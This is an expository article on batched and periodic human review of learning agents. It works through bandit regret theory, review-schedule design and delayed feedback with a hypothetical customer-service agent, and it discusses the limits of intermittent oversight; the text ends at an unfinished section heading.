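# Batched and periodic human review of learning agents

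## Learning agents and supervisors who are not always there

A learning agent is a computer system that takes actions, receives some signal of how well they turned out, and adjusts its later actions. Under batched or periodic human review, the person responsible for the agent checks its work at intervals, such as every evening or every Monday, and the agent runs unattended in between. Medicine has long worked this way. Perchet, Rigollet and colleagues (2016) point out in *Batched Bandit Problems* that doctors in all clinical trials treat patients in groups and use the results from one group to shape the treatment of the next, because waiting for each patient's outcome before treating another is impractical.

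Some users of AI agents are also moving towards supervising them only intermittently. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) defines an agent as an AI system with tools that let it act, such as by running code or sending messages. In Claude Code, the company's programming agent, the median stretch of work without human input lasted about 45 seconds, but the 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. Digiday's *At S4 Capital's Monks, agents can run autonomously, unsupervised for days* reports that the agency Monks lets coding agents work unsupervised for 36 to 48 hours. The claim that they made no mistakes in such runs comes from an executive. Among the software developers in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), the form of oversight that came up most was checking and correcting an agent's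 output after it had finished.

### A thousand requests a day

A hypothetical company uses an agent for customer service. The agent handles 1,000 requests a day for 1,000 days, a total of 1,000,000. It has ten ways of handling a request, such as sending a help article, offering a replacement, crediting the customer's account or asking for more detail. Every evening a supervisor reviews the day's record. A request scores 1 if the customer's problem is solved and 0 otherwise. The arithmetic is the same whether the agent adjusts itself from those results or an engineer retrains it overnight.

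This is close to the multi-armed bandit problem, named after a gambler choosing among slot machines that look identical but pay differently. *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (Slivkins, 2019) describes the basic version. In each round, the learner picks one option and collects a reward drawn from a fixed probability distribution that the learner does not know. In the example, an action is the choice of one of the ten ways to handle one request. The horizon, T, is the total number of actions, here 1,000,000. Feedback is whatever the agent learns about how an action went, and it covers only the option the agent chose. If the agent credited the account, nobody finds out whether a help article would have worked. A policy is a rule that determines which action to take in which situation. It can be as simple as "Always send the help article", or it can treat billing questions differently from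 broken parcels.

At a review, the supervisor sees what the agent has done and can answer questions, correct it, change it or stop it. All the actions between one review and the next form a batch, and their feedback arrives together at the end. In the definition that Perchet and colleagues use, choices within a batch may depend only on results from earlier batches. If reviews happen at the end of each day, the agent can't use the outcome of Tuesday's first request when it handles Tuesday's last. Yu and Oh (2026), in *Practical and Optimal Algorithm for Linear Contextual Bandits with Rare Parameter Updates*, stress that batched feedback limits only when outcomes become available; the agent still reads each new request before it acts.

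One generous assumption holds for now: by evening the supervisor knows, correctly, how all 1,000 requests turned out.

### Regret in numbers

Some desks get easy customers and some get hard ones, so a raw count of solved requests is a poor measure of how well an agent learns. The usual measure is regret, the shortfall against a policy chosen for comparison. Slivkins compares the agent with the best single option. If μ* is that option's average reward and μ(a) the average reward of option a, then

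R(T) = μ* × T − [μ(a₁) + μ(a₂) + … + μ(a_T)],

where a₁, a₂ and so on are the options the agent actually picked. The formula uses averages, so a run of lucky or unlucky customers does not count.

In a simpler case with two options instead of ten, option A solves 80% of requests and option B solves 70%. An agent that always used A would solve 800,000 requests on average over the whole period. One that tossed a coin each time would, on average, use B for half the requests and solve 750,000, which gives a regret of 50,000. With two options, regret equals the gap between them (here 0.1) times the expected number of times the agent picks the worse one, a shortcut that Perchet and colleagues also use.

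Suppose the agent instead spends its first day experimenting, with 500 requests for each option, and from the second day uses whichever did better. Trying B on 500 requests adds 500 × 0.1 = 50 requests to the expected regret. There is also a roughly 1 in 8,000 chance that B looks better after the first day by luck, and the agent would then lose 99,900 requests over the remaining 999 days. Weighted by its probability, that loss adds about 12. The total expected regret is around 62 requests in a million, which is very low.

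Regret is a sum, however, so later successes can make up for any earlier failure. This makes it a fair measure of unanswered questions about parcels but a poor one of irreparable damage.

### Exploration and exploitation

The first day in that plan is exploration and the other 999 are exploitation. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi (2012), in *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems*, describe the trade-off as a balance between staying with the option that has given the highest rewards so far and trying others that might give higher rewards in future. An agent that never explores may stay with B for 1,000 days because B happened to work on the first morning. If the agent never stops exploring, it keeps giving some customers the worse treatment long after the evidence has shown which one is better.

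One day of exploration was plenty when the options were ten percentage points apart. The table shows the expected regret, in requests, if B instead solves 79% of requests and the agent experiments for a fixed number of days before committing to one option. The calculation uses the normal approximation for the chance of a wrong choice.

| Days of experimenting | A solves 80%, B solves 70% | A solves 80%, B solves 79% |
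|---|---|---|
| 1 | about 62 | about 3,480 |
| 40 | 2,000 | about 264 |

With the small gap, one day of trials leaves the agent with about a 35% chance of picking the wrong option and keeping it for years. Forty days of trials nearly remove that risk, but they are a waste when the gap is large. In general, the number of trials needed grows with one over the square of the gap, while each trial of the worse option loses only the gap (*Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty*, 2025). A gap ten times smaller therefore takes about a hundred times as many trials, and the total loss is about ten times as large.

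The agent does not know the gap beforehand, so it cannot know which row of the table to choose. Instead, it can check the results as it goes and stop exploring once they are clear. In a simple version described by Slivkins, the agent alternates between the two options and keeps a range around each option's average result, extending √(2 ln T / n) to either side after n trials of that option. It drops an option once its entire range lies below the other's. If the agent fixes the length of exploration in advance without knowing the gap, Slivkins's upper bound on regret grows like T^(2/3). With the stopping rule, the bound grows like √T. When T is a million requests, those are 10,000 and 1,000, ignoring constants and logarithms.

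The rule is cautious. With the ten-point gap, it would typically alternate for about 22,000 requests, or 22 days, and lose about 1,100 of them. That is far more than the lucky guess of one day in the table loses, but the rule does not require knowing the gap. Under the evening schedule, the agent can compare the options only at the end of the day, so it stops less than a day late. It therefore sends at most 500 more requests to the worse option and loses at most 50 more. This hints that a learner may need few rounds of feedback.

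The schedule also affects what the agent should try and when. Perchet and colleagues observe that exploring in the last batch is pointless because no later decision can use the results. On day 1,000, the agent should do what has worked best so far.

### What a review supplies

So far, the evening review has only provided information about which actions were right. The supervisor can also use it to authorize a changed policy or a new kind of action, or to intervene by stopping the agent or undoing what it did. A review schedule that is good enough for one of these purposes may fail badly for another.

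The outcome of a request at nine in the morning is just as informative at six in the evening. The loss from waiting comes from the agent following yesterday's policy for one more day, and is at most 100 requests when the options are ten points apart.

Approval can usually wait too, provided the agent doesn't act before getting it. Suppose that after 200 days the record suggests an eleventh way of handling requests, a cash refund. If the agent holds the idea until evening, the company loses a few hours of whatever it would have gained from refunds. The companion report to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites a framework from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority that calls for human approval in four cases: high-stakes decisions, irreversible actions, outlier behaviour, and boundaries set by the user. An evening review can handle many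 of these. But the supervisor is then approving a rule for the next thousand requests, which takes more foresight than judging a single refund.

Scheduled review is weakest when a supervisor needs to intervene. The same companion report defines interruptibility as the ability of human operators to pause, redirect, stop and reverse an agent's actions safely "at any point", which a daily review does not allow. If a fault at nine o'clock makes the agent credit the wrong accounts, the supervisor may find hundreds of bad credits in the evening and cancel them. If the fault makes it send customers' records to strangers, the supervisor cannot undo the disclosure. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) makes the same point, that rollback as a tool of oversight may be impossible for agents that take consequential and irreversible actions.

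Anthropic sampled nearly a million individual tool uses by agents and found that 0.8% appeared irreversible. The company's own model classified them, and its example of an irreversible action, sending an email to a customer, is usually harmless. Still, at the same rate, there would be eight actions a day on the service desk that no evening review could undo, or 8,000 over the horizon.

Some oversight proposals already schedule these jobs separately. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) divides oversight into monitoring, assessing risk, deciding and intervening, and asks the designer to state separately whether monitoring and intervention happen continuously, on a schedule, or in response to an event. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) adds that checking is still needed when people stop approving each step. Someone must set beforehand what the agent is authorized to do, the system must keep enough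 evidence during the run to show where things went wrong, and someone must validate and repair afterwards. For the service desk, that means reading each evening what the agent did that day and also deciding what it may do the next day.

### Arrangements that resemble a schedule

Under constant supervision, a person approves every action before the agent takes it, or watches closely enough to step in. At 30 seconds a request, approving 1,000 requests takes eight hours and twenty minutes, about a full working day for one person. The Singapore companion report calls approving each action impossible once agents carry out long chains of actions, and it lists "batch review" among the alternatives. It also reports a warning from the AI companies Anthropic and Perplexity that people who confirm prompt after prompt begin to approve without reading.

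Claude Code's users seem to move away from step-by-step approval by choice as they gain experience. New users let the agent run without manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions do so in over 40%. The experienced users also interrupt more often, in around 9% of the agent's turns compared with 5% for beginners. Anthropic takes this as a sign of active monitoring. If that is right, these users have loosened their supervision but still watch the agent while it works, unlike a reviewer who only checks its work in the evening.

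A mentor is a supervisor who, when asked, shows the action they would take in the present situation. Handing a decision to the mentor in this way is called deferral. In the model of Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, the agent may ask at any time step, and the aim is for it to ask less and less often as it learns. They measure regret against the mentor, who need not be perfect. On the service desk, if the mentor would solve 78% of requests and the agent solves 77%, the agent's regret is 10,000 requests, even if some better policy could have reached 80%. (Plaut and colleagues themselves are mainly concerned with the chance of avoiding disaster, which they multiply across time steps instead of adding up.)

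An agent with a mentor can get help whenever it is in doubt, but an agent with an evening supervisor gets help only at six o'clock. If a confusing request comes in at ten in the morning, the agent has to act on its own judgement or leave the customer waiting for eight hours. A safety proof that assumes the agent can get help at any time does not cover this case, unless every doubtful request can wait.

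Late feedback is the easiest of the three to confuse with batching. Joulani, György and Szepesvári (2013), in *Online Learning under Delayed Feedback*, study learners whose results arrive some time after the action. For example, a customer may write back three days later to report that the replacement works. Such results can arrive at any hour, and the agent can use each one as it comes. Under a review schedule the day's results arrive together, so feedback on the first request of the morning is delayed all day, while feedback on the last is hardly delayed at all. Both kinds of delay can occur together, as when the customer's letter sits in the file until the evening. But late feedback only gives the agent information, whereas a reviewer can also approve a new kind of action or stop the agent.

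The service desk's supervisor is therefore absent for almost all of the agent's actions, cannot be reached when the agent is unsure, and can change what it does only at set times. This raises the questions of how often the supervisor must review the agent's work and what the agent may do between reviews.

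## How few rounds of feedback a learner needs

If the service desk's supervisor only had to supply information, four well-timed reviews in 1,000 days would bring the agent close to what it could achieve with feedback after every request. This follows from the theory of batched bandits, which Perchet and colleagues developed chiefly with clinical trials in mind. A new drug goes through the phases required by the US Food and Drug Administration or, less formally, a pilot, a full trial and then general use. The early stages are mostly exploration and the last is exploitation. Perchet and colleagues noted that statisticians had paid little attention to how many of these stages, or batches, a trial needs and how large each should be.

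### The batched bandit model

The agent chooses T times among K options, called arms. Option i has a fixed average reward μᵢ. Its gap, Δᵢ = μ* − μᵢ, is how far that average falls below the best option's average, μ*. A list of times t₁ < t₂ < … < t_M = T, called the grid, divides the T choices into M batches. In batch j, which runs from t_{j−1} + 1 to t_j, the agent's choices may depend only on results up to t_{j−1}.

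When M = T, the learner gets feedback after every action, as in the ordinary bandit problem. The final review comes when no actions are left, so M batches give the learner M − 1 usable reviews. With M = 1, the learner gets no feedback it can use.

Gao, Han and colleagues (2019), in *Batched Multi-armed Bandits Problem*, distinguish two kinds of grid. The designer fixes a static grid before the first action. With an adaptive grid, the agent decides at each review when the next one will be, based on the results so far.

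### Dropping the worse options in batches

Perchet and colleagues use a policy called explore-then-commit for two options. It works like the stopping rule Slivkins describes, except that the agent can check for a clear winner only at reviews. If the last usable review shows no clear winner, the agent commits to whichever option has the better average, a step Perchet and colleagues call "go for broke".

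Gao and colleagues extend this to K options with an algorithm called BaSE, short for batched successive elimination:

1. At the start, all K options are active.
2. In every batch except the last, the agent uses each active option the same number of times.
3. At each review, the agent compares the average result of each active option with the highest average. It drops an option that is behind by at least √(γ log(TK) / τ). Here τ is the number of trials each active option has had so far, log is the natural logarithm and γ is a constant that sets how cautious the test is.
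4. In the last batch, the agent uses only the surviving option with the best average.

The lead needed to drop an option shrinks as trials accumulate. Gao and colleagues prove that, for noise of variance 1 and γ of at least 12, there is a probability of at least 1 − 2/(TK) that the best option survives every review and each worse option is dropped by the first review after it has been tried 4γ log(TK)/Δᵢ² times. On the service desk, the chance of failure is at most about one in five million.

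Suppose option A solves 80% of requests, B 79%, C 70% and the other seven 60% each. The table shows a typical run with five batches and γ = 1. Gao and colleagues use that value of γ in their simulations, although their proof does not cover it.

| Review | Trials of each active option | Lead needed to drop an option | Options dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | 125 | 36 percentage points | none |
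| Day 44 | about 4,400 | 6 points | C and the seven weakest |
| Day 263 | about 114,000 | 1.2 points | usually none |
| Day 640 | about 303,000 | 0.7 points | B |

The agent loses about 9,700 requests in this run, compared with 151,000 if it chose at random throughout. It loses about 6,500 of them in the second batch, because the test on day 1 is too conservative to drop options that trail by 20 points. An agent that applied the same test after every request would lose about 2,300. Four reviews therefore avoid most of the loss, but in this example the agent still loses about four times as much as it would with constant feedback.

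### Where to place the reviews

The best time for a review depends on the gap, and nobody knows the gap in advance. One approach is to plan for the worst case. A tiny gap does little harm even if the agent never detects it, and a large one soon shows up in the results, so the most harmful gap lies in between. With constant feedback and two options, the most harmful gap is about 1/√T, or 0.001 on the service desk, and leads to a loss of about √T = 1,000 requests.

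The worst-case schedule follows from a short calculation that ignores constants, logarithms and the number of options. After t trials, the agent can detect a gap of about 1/√t. Any option that survives the review at t_{j−1} therefore probably trails by no more than 1/√t_{j−1}. If the agent keeps using it until t_j, it loses at most

t_j × 1/√t_{j−1}.

The designer wants no batch to be much more expensive than the others, and so sets this loss to the same amount, a, in each of them. That gives

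t_j = a√t_{j−1}.

In the first batch the agent has learned nothing yet and could lose up to one whole request per action, so that batch should have length a. The most that any batch can lose is therefore also roughly a.

The batches then end at a, a^1.5, a^1.75 and so on, and the last ends at a^(2−2^(1−M)). This must equal T, so a = T^(1/(2−2^(1−M))). Perchet and colleagues call the result the minimax grid, because it minimizes the maximum regret. (Their own version includes a logarithmic correction, which Gao and colleagues leave out.)

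For the service desk and M = 5, a is about 1,250. The four usable reviews come after roughly 1,250, 44,000, 263,000 and 640,000 requests, or near days 1, 44, 263 and 640. On day 44 the agent can detect gaps of about half a percentage point. If an option trails by slightly less than that and stays in use until day 263, the loss is about 263,000 × 0.0048, or 1,250 requests. By day 640 the agent can detect gaps of about an eighth of a point, and the same calculation for the last batch also gives 1,250.

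The alternative is to compare the agent's loss with what it would lose at the same gap with constant feedback. Even with constant feedback, the agent would lose about 1/Δ, because detecting a gap of Δ takes about 1/Δ² trials. On the geometric grid, each batch ends b = T^(1/M) times as late as the one before, so the first review after the gap becomes detectable comes within b times the number of trials needed to detect it. The agent therefore loses at most about b times as much as it would with constant feedback, whatever the gap.

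With M = 6, b is 10, and the usable reviews come after 10, 100, 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 requests. The first two fall within the first few hours. In the example with A, B and C, this schedule loses about 4,800 requests, half as many as the minimax grid with four reviews. It has one more review, but it loses less mainly because it drops the seven weakest options on day 10 instead of day 44. Its drawback is that the choice for the last 900 days is based on 100 days of evidence. Perchet and colleagues calculate that the geometric grid's worst-case regret grows like T^((M+1)/(2M)). For M = 6, that is about 3,200, compared with 1,100 for the minimax grid.

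### Why log log T and log T batches are enough

Up to logarithmic factors, Gao and colleagues prove that BaSE has a worst-case regret of at most

√K × T^(1/(2−2^(1−M)))

on the minimax grid, and a regret of at most

K × T^(1/M) / Δ_min

on the geometric grid, where Δ_min is the smallest gap between the best option and any worse one. The table shows the powers of T in these bounds for T = 1,000,000. The last column is a multiplier for K/Δ_min and not a number of requests, so the two columns of powers cannot be compared with each other.

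| Batches (M) | Usable reviews | Worst-case bound: T^(1/(2−2^(1−M))) | Gap-dependent bound: T^(1/M) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 2 | 1 | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| 3 | 2 | about 2,700 | 100 |
| 5 | 4 | about 1,250 | about 16 |
| 10 | 9 | about 1,007 | about 4 |
| 20 | 19 | about 1,000 | about 2 |
| Constant feedback | after every action | 1,000 | about 1 |

In the worst-case column, the excess over constant feedback is a factor of T^(1/(2(2^M−1))). One more batch roughly doubles 2^M − 1, so it reduces this factor to about its square root. For a million requests, the factor falls from 1,000 with one batch to 10, 2.7, 1.6 and 1.25 with two, three, four and five. It becomes a small constant once M is about log₂ log T, which is just under 4 for a million requests. Squaring the horizon to a trillion requests adds only one batch.

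The geometric factor T^(1/M) shrinks more slowly. It falls to 2 when M reaches log₂ T, which is about 20 for the service desk, and squaring the horizon doubles that to 40. Researchers summarize these results by saying that about log log T batches are enough for the best worst-case regret and about log T for the best gap-dependent regret.

The desk's actual regret can be well above these powers. With ten options, the worst-case figure rises from 1,250 to about 3,950. The logarithmic terms in the theorem multiply that by another nine, and a constant whose value Gao and colleagues do not give multiplies it again. The theory is much more useful for judging how little a sixth batch would add than for predicting how many requests the agent will lose.

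Gao and colleagues credit Cesa-Bianchi, Dekel and Shamir with showing in 2013, in a study of learners penalized for switching options, that about log log T batches are enough in the worst case. The schedule also works with other learning rules. *Batched Thompson Sampling for Multi-Armed Bandits* (2021) combines the minimax grid with Thompson sampling, in which the agent picks each option with its probability of being the best, given the results so far. For two options, the paper proves a regret of order √(T ln T) with at most log log T batches.

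Ma, Chen and Scarlett (2026), in *Batched Kernelized Bandits*, study a setting where the options are points on a continuous scale, such as sizes of a goodwill credit, and neighbouring points give similar results. They start from an earlier schedule in which the first batch has length √T and each later batch has length √(T × the previous batch's length). With a million requests, the reviews fall near days 1, 33, 210 and 632, quite close to the minimax grid.

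### Why fewer reviews would not do

Even a cleverer agent could not manage with far fewer reviews. Perchet and colleagues prove this by comparing two worlds, one where A is better than B by Δ and one where B is better by Δ. The agent does not know which world it is in. After n results with noise of variance 1, any rule for choosing between A and B is wrong with probability at least ¼ × exp(−nΔ²/2), averaged over the two worlds. When Δ is 1/√n, this lower bound is about 15%.

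During a batch, the agent has only the evidence it had at the start. If the gap is 1/√t_{j−1}, it therefore makes the wrong choice at least 15% of the time until t_j, and its expected loss is of the order of t_j/√t_{j−1}. The minimax grid keeps this quantity constant across batches. A five-batch grid that kept it below 1,250 in every batch would end before the millionth request, so at least one batch must reach that level, wherever the designer puts the reviews. The same argument for the gap-dependent bound uses the ratio t_j/t_{j−1}, which must be at least T^(1/M) in at least one of the M batches.

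When there are more options, the agent has to divide the same number of trials among them. Gao and colleagues compare K worlds, each with a different best option, and show that the agent can then miss a gap about √K times as large, which is the source of the √K in the worst-case bound.

These proofs choose the gap to fit the weakest batch in the grid. That is easy if the grid is static, but *Batched Nonparametric Contextual Bandits* (2024) points out that the review times on an adaptive grid aren't known in advance, so one can't tell which batch will be the weakest.

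Gao and colleagues solve this by dividing the 1,000 days into fixed stretches. For M = 5, the boundaries are the minimax times, near days 1, 44, 263 and 640, which make five stretches. The agent has only four usable reviews, so at least one stretch has no review. If it asks for reviews on days 1, 30, 300 and 700, for example, there is none between days 44 and 263. On day 30 it can detect a gap of about 0.6 percentage points, and if it misses a gap of that size until day 300, it loses about 1,700 requests.

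Adaptive timing doesn't help, because the agent can't predict from its results so far which stretch between reviews will bring the largest losses. Those losses occur when the gap between the options is still too small to detect, so the agent has no evidence that it should ask for an earlier review.

The lower bound for adaptive grids is weaker than the one for static grids by a factor of M², and Gao and colleagues leave open whether that factor can be removed. It hardly matters as T grows, because M grows so slowly, but with five batches it is 25. Under the theorem, adaptive timing could still help noticeably for a desk with a million requests, even though it cannot change the growth rate by much. Ma and colleagues' adaptive lower bounds for their continuous setting also lose a factor that is a power of the number of batches.

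Gao and colleagues show that at least about log T/log log T batches are necessary for the gap-dependent regret, slightly fewer than the log T known to be enough. *Optimal Batched Linear Bandits* (2024) proves that three batches can be enough for optimal regret and two cannot. The results are compatible because the second holds the gaps fixed while T grows without limit, so eventually even a short early batch is long enough to reveal them. The lower bound of Gao and colleagues allows the hardest gap to shrink as T grows, which makes it the more useful comparison for a desk with a fixed million requests and unknown gaps.

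Letting batch lengths depend on the results does have a benefit when the gaps differ widely. Esfandiari, Karbasi and colleagues (2020), in *Regret Bounds for Batched Bandits*, also drop options batch by batch, but they fix the number of trials per surviving option, so a batch becomes shorter when fewer options are left. Their regret bound is

9 × T^(1/M) × ln(2KTM) × Σ 1/Δᵢ,

where the sum runs over all the worse options. It replaces K/Δ_min in the bound of Gao and colleagues, which charges every option as if it were as hard to rule out as the closest rival. In the service-desk example, K/Δ_min is 1,000, while the sum is only 145. When all the worse options trail by the same amount, as in the hardest cases, the two are almost equal and the advantage disappears. Even the improved bound is loose. With 20 batches it allows a loss of about 52,000 requests in the example, where a typical run of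 BaSE with only five batches loses fewer than 10,000.

### What the simulations found

Perchet and colleagues simulated a choice between two options with average rewards of 0.6 and 0.5. They compared their policies, which had five batches, with UCB2, an established algorithm that updates more often. They used four kinds of random reward, including success or failure and a heavy-tailed distribution with frequent extreme values, and ran each policy 100 times for every horizon.

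With so few batches, the minimax grid had lower regret than the geometric grid or equally spaced reviews. UCB2 generally did even better, except on heavy-tailed rewards, but it needed roughly 50 batches. For normally distributed rewards and horizons between 10,000 and 40,000, the minimax grid beat UCB2 with a tenth of the batches. Perchet and colleagues give the example of a medical study that measures outcomes six months after treatment. The study would take a year and a half on the minimax schedule, but could take up to 28 years with UCB2, which might need as many as 56 batches.

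By default, Gao and colleagues simulated 50,000 actions with three options and three batches. The best option had an average reward of 0.6 and the other two 0.5. They varied these settings one at a time and compared BaSE with UCB1, which updates after every action. The minimax grid typically had the lowest regret of the three grids they tried, and four batches appeared to be enough for BaSE to come close to UCB1. With two options, BaSE also had lower regret than the explore-then-commit policy of Perchet and colleagues.

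Both papers therefore support the theory, but on fairly easy problems. Over a horizon of 50,000, a learner loses the most when the gap is about 0.45 percentage points, and a gap of ten points is more than 20 times that. In the example with A, B and C, A and B are one point apart, and the agent needs until day 640 to distinguish them.

### What the results assume

The most important assumption is that each option's reward distribution stays fixed, so a result from day 1 is as good a guide to day 900 as one from day 899. The long final batches depend on this assumption, and they are a bad idea if customers or products change.

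The designer must also know the horizon T, because a depends on it. Suppose the service desk stays open for 10,000 days instead of 1,000 and nobody schedules another review. The desk could then lose 12,500 requests instead of 1,250 because of a gap of an eighth of a percentage point that went unnoticed on day 640.

When the horizon is unknown, a common remedy is to guess one and restart with a longer guess when time runs out. Kalkanlı and Özgür (2021), in *Batched Thompson Sampling*, explain why this works for the geometric grid but not for the minimax grid. If each guess is a fixed multiple of the last, the restarts alone raise the number of batches to about log T. Guesses that grow much faster need few restarts, but regret then rises well above √T.

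The paper's own method can be run without knowing T, the total number of actions, in advance. It counts how often the agent switches between options and ends a batch when the count for some option has grown by a set factor. As the agent becomes surer of the best option, it switches less, so the batches get longer. For a fixed number of options, the method needs at most about log T batches, and on average about log log T if the gaps in average reward between options are also fixed. In simulations with 100,000 actions and 1,000 repetitions, it matched ordinary Thompson sampling with roughly 100 batches, and one setting used as few as 15.

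Most of these results also assume that the designer or the agent chooses when reviews happen. On a real service desk, the timing may depend on when the supervisor is available. Qiao and Wu (2026), in *Adversarially Batched Online Learning*, analyse review times imposed by someone else. They measure a schedule's difficulty by α, the largest ratio of a batch's length to the number of earlier observations (for the first batch, the ratio is taken to be its length). On a geometric grid, α is about T^(1/M). They prove a worst-case regret of about √(αKT) and show that for some schedules no algorithm can do much better.

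The ratio shows why an early absence does more damage than a late one. If the supervisor is away for 100 days after day 10, the agent handles 100,000 requests using evidence from only 10,000, a ratio of 10. If the same absence begins on day 500, the ratio is 0.2.

The agent also needs enough memory to track how each option has done from one batch to the next. *Few Batches or Little Memory, But Not Both* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) proves that an agent with K options and W bits of memory needs at least about K/W batches for near-optimal worst-case regret, even if it can use earlier results to decide when each batch ends. This is because the agent can use only what it has stored in those W bits when it starts the next batch. For ten options, a few hundred bits hold all the necessary tallies, so the limit is irrelevant to the service desk, though it could matter to an advertising system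 that chooses among millions of options.

The theory also assumes a limit on how much reward a single action can lose. Esfandiari and colleagues assume rewards between 0 and 1, while Gao and colleagues allow normally distributed rewards but cap the gap in average reward between the best option and any other at √K. Without such a limit, the agent could lose any amount of reward in the first batch alone, because it tries every option about equally often in that batch.

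Finally, the feedback has to be accurate. Random errors that affect all options equally only slow the agent's learning, but a bias in favour of one option can mislead it permanently. If the supervisor overrates B by two percentage points, B appears to solve 81% of requests and A only 80%. On day 640, the agent will probably drop A and use B for the remaining 360 days, leaving about 3,600 more requests unsolved than if it had used A. BaSE never tries a dropped option again, so even accurate feedback on B later will not bring A back.

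## Daily reviews, late feedback and a changing world

In the four-review schedule, the reviews fall near days 1, 44, 263 and 640, so the last two gaps between reviews are about seven months and more than a year. Most supervisors instead check the record every evening, every Monday or whenever they have time. If the options' success rates never change, the agent loses very little with daily or weekly reviews. If they do change, the loss depends mainly on the time between reviews.

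### Equal intervals in a stable world

With evening reviews, the agent drops a bad option less than a day later than it would with constant feedback. If b is the number of actions between reviews and Δ is the option's gap (how much less reward it gives per action, on average, than the best option), the delay reduces expected total reward by at most b × Δ. This loss occurs once for each worse option, whether the desk stays open for 1,000 days or 10,000.

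The table shows typical runs of BaSE, the elimination algorithm from the previous section, with the same ten options. Option A solves 80% of requests, B 79%, C 70% and the other seven 60% each.

| Reviews | Usable reviews | Requests lost |
|---|---|---|
| After every request | 999,999 | about 2,300 |
| Daily | 999 | about 2,500 |
| Weekly | 142 | about 2,900 |
| Every 30 days | 33 | about 6,200 |
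| Days 1, 44, 263 and 640 | 4 | about 9,700 |

With daily reviews, the agent loses only about 160 more requests than it would with constant feedback. Monthly reviews do noticeably worse because the agent spends the whole first month trying all ten options equally, although five days would be enough to rule out the seven weakest.

### Reading a batch as a set of delays

Research on delayed feedback leads to the same conclusion, because a batch is one pattern of delays. An algorithm that can cope with any delays can also cope with batches. With daily reviews, the delay falls from 999 requests for the first request of the day to zero for the last, and the agent never waits for more than 1,000 results at once.

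Joulani and colleagues show how to convert an ordinary bandit algorithm into one that tolerates delays when reward distributions are fixed. The agent keeps a queue of unused results for each option. When the ordinary algorithm picks an option, the agent feeds it a result from that option's queue, and the algorithm makes its next pick. If the queue is empty, the agent uses that option on real customers until a result arrives. The order of the results doesn't matter because all results for an option, such as the help article, come from the same distribution. The ordinary algorithm runs as if there were no delay, and the only waste is the results left over in the queues.

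For each option, the number of wasted uses is at most the largest number of its results outstanding at once. Joulani and colleagues bound the extra regret by multiplying that number by the option's gap and adding up the products. On the service desk, the agent could spend a whole day on each of the nine worse options before learning anything about them, which would add 1,510 requests to its regret.

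That figure is too pessimistic for an agent that divides each day among several options. *Improved Best-of-Both-Worlds Regret for Bandits with Delayed Feedback* (Schlisselberg, Lancewicki and colleagues, 2025) reduces the extra term to the number of outstanding results times the average gap. Its algorithm waits until an option is behind by several times the usual margin before dropping it. It therefore drops options roughly from worst to best, so a very bad option is unlikely to remain when only a few are left and each handles a large share of the requests. On the desk the average gap is 0.151, so daily reviews add about 151 requests, ignoring constants, which is close to the 160 in the table. A lower bound for constant delays has the same form, so no algorithm can improve on this in general.

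*The Impact of Batch Learning in Stochastic Linear Bandits* (2022) seems at first to contradict this. Provodin, Gajane and colleagues prove that with equal batches of size b, a policy's regret over T actions is at most b times the regret it would have over T/b actions with constant feedback. If regret with constant feedback grows like √T, the upper bound for daily reviews is 1,000 × √1,000, or about 31,600 requests.

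The two results are compatible because Provodin and colleagues prove only an upper limit. Their proof compares the batched agent with a naive one that makes each decision once, repeats it 1,000 times and then learns from only the first result. A sensible agent uses the other 999 as well. They accept the looser limit because they want it to hold for many policies, without examining how each one works. They still have to assume that a policy's regret per action falls over time and that it decides at least as well after a history in which it chose the best option more often. The last assumption is questionable, since an agent that has only tried A has no information about B.

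### When success rates can change arbitrarily

Everything so far relies on old results remaining valid. At the opposite extreme, called the adversarial setting, the rewards can follow any sequence, as if an opponent had written it down before the first request. Regret is now the gap between the agent's total reward and that of the single option that would have done best over all 1,000 days.

Esfandiari and colleagues show why a fixed review schedule hurts performance in this setting. They consider two options and toss a coin for each batch to decide which one succeeds on every request in it, while the other fails on all of them. The agent cannot predict the coin, so it solves half of all requests on average, whatever its strategy. But over 1,000 daily batches, one of the options will typically win about 513 days by luck, and always choosing that option would solve 12,600 more requests than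 the agent does. With constant feedback, the agent would learn from the first request of each day which option was working.

In general, the luckier option comes out ahead by about √B batches of T/B requests each, which is T/√B. Since B = T/b, this equals √(bT). Esfandiari and colleagues prove that regret must be at least of this order for any schedule of B batches fixed in advance, and that an agent with equal batches can achieve

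√(T × (K + T/B)),

up to logarithms. When batches are much longer than the number of options, this is again about √(bT).

| Review interval | b | √(bT) |
|---|---|---|
| Every request | 1 | 1,000 |
| One day | 1,000 | about 31,600 |
| One week | 7,000 | about 84,000 |

These figures ignore constants and logarithms, so they are useful only for comparing schedules. The supervisor must review four times as often to halve the loss. With ten options, matching the growth rate of constant feedback would take a review about every ten requests, or 100,000 in total, whereas four or five reviews were nearly enough in a stable world.

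Another algorithm from Joulani and colleagues makes it easier to see where the square root comes from. The agent runs 1,000 independent copies of a learner. One copy handles the first request of every day, another the second, and so on. Each copy gets its result before it acts again, so it faces an ordinary bandit problem with 1,000 rounds. It loses about √1,000, or 32, requests, so together the copies lose about 32,000.

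With ten options, each copy would lose about 100 requests because it has to learn about every option on its own, for a total of about 100,000. Esfandiari and colleagues get a bound of only about 31,800 because they use a delay-tolerant algorithm that pools all the day's requests into the same estimates. To apply it, they treat each result as arriving at most T/B requests late.

Late feedback therefore adds a fixed amount to regret in a stable world but multiplies it in an arbitrary one. *A Best-of-Both-Worlds Algorithm for Bandits with Delayed Feedback* (Masoudian, Zimmert and Seldin, 2022) gives one algorithm that handles both, so nobody has to know in advance which world the desk is in. With a fixed delay of d actions, its regret for arbitrary rewards is of order √(KT) + √(dT log K), which is the best possible. If the distributions are fixed, the delay adds only a term proportional to d.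 Schlisselberg and colleagues improve the guarantee for fixed distributions, and in the arbitrary case they replace dT with the sum of all delays. For daily reviews that sum is about 500 million, and its square root is about 22,000, the same order as before.

### If the supervisor picks the next review along the way

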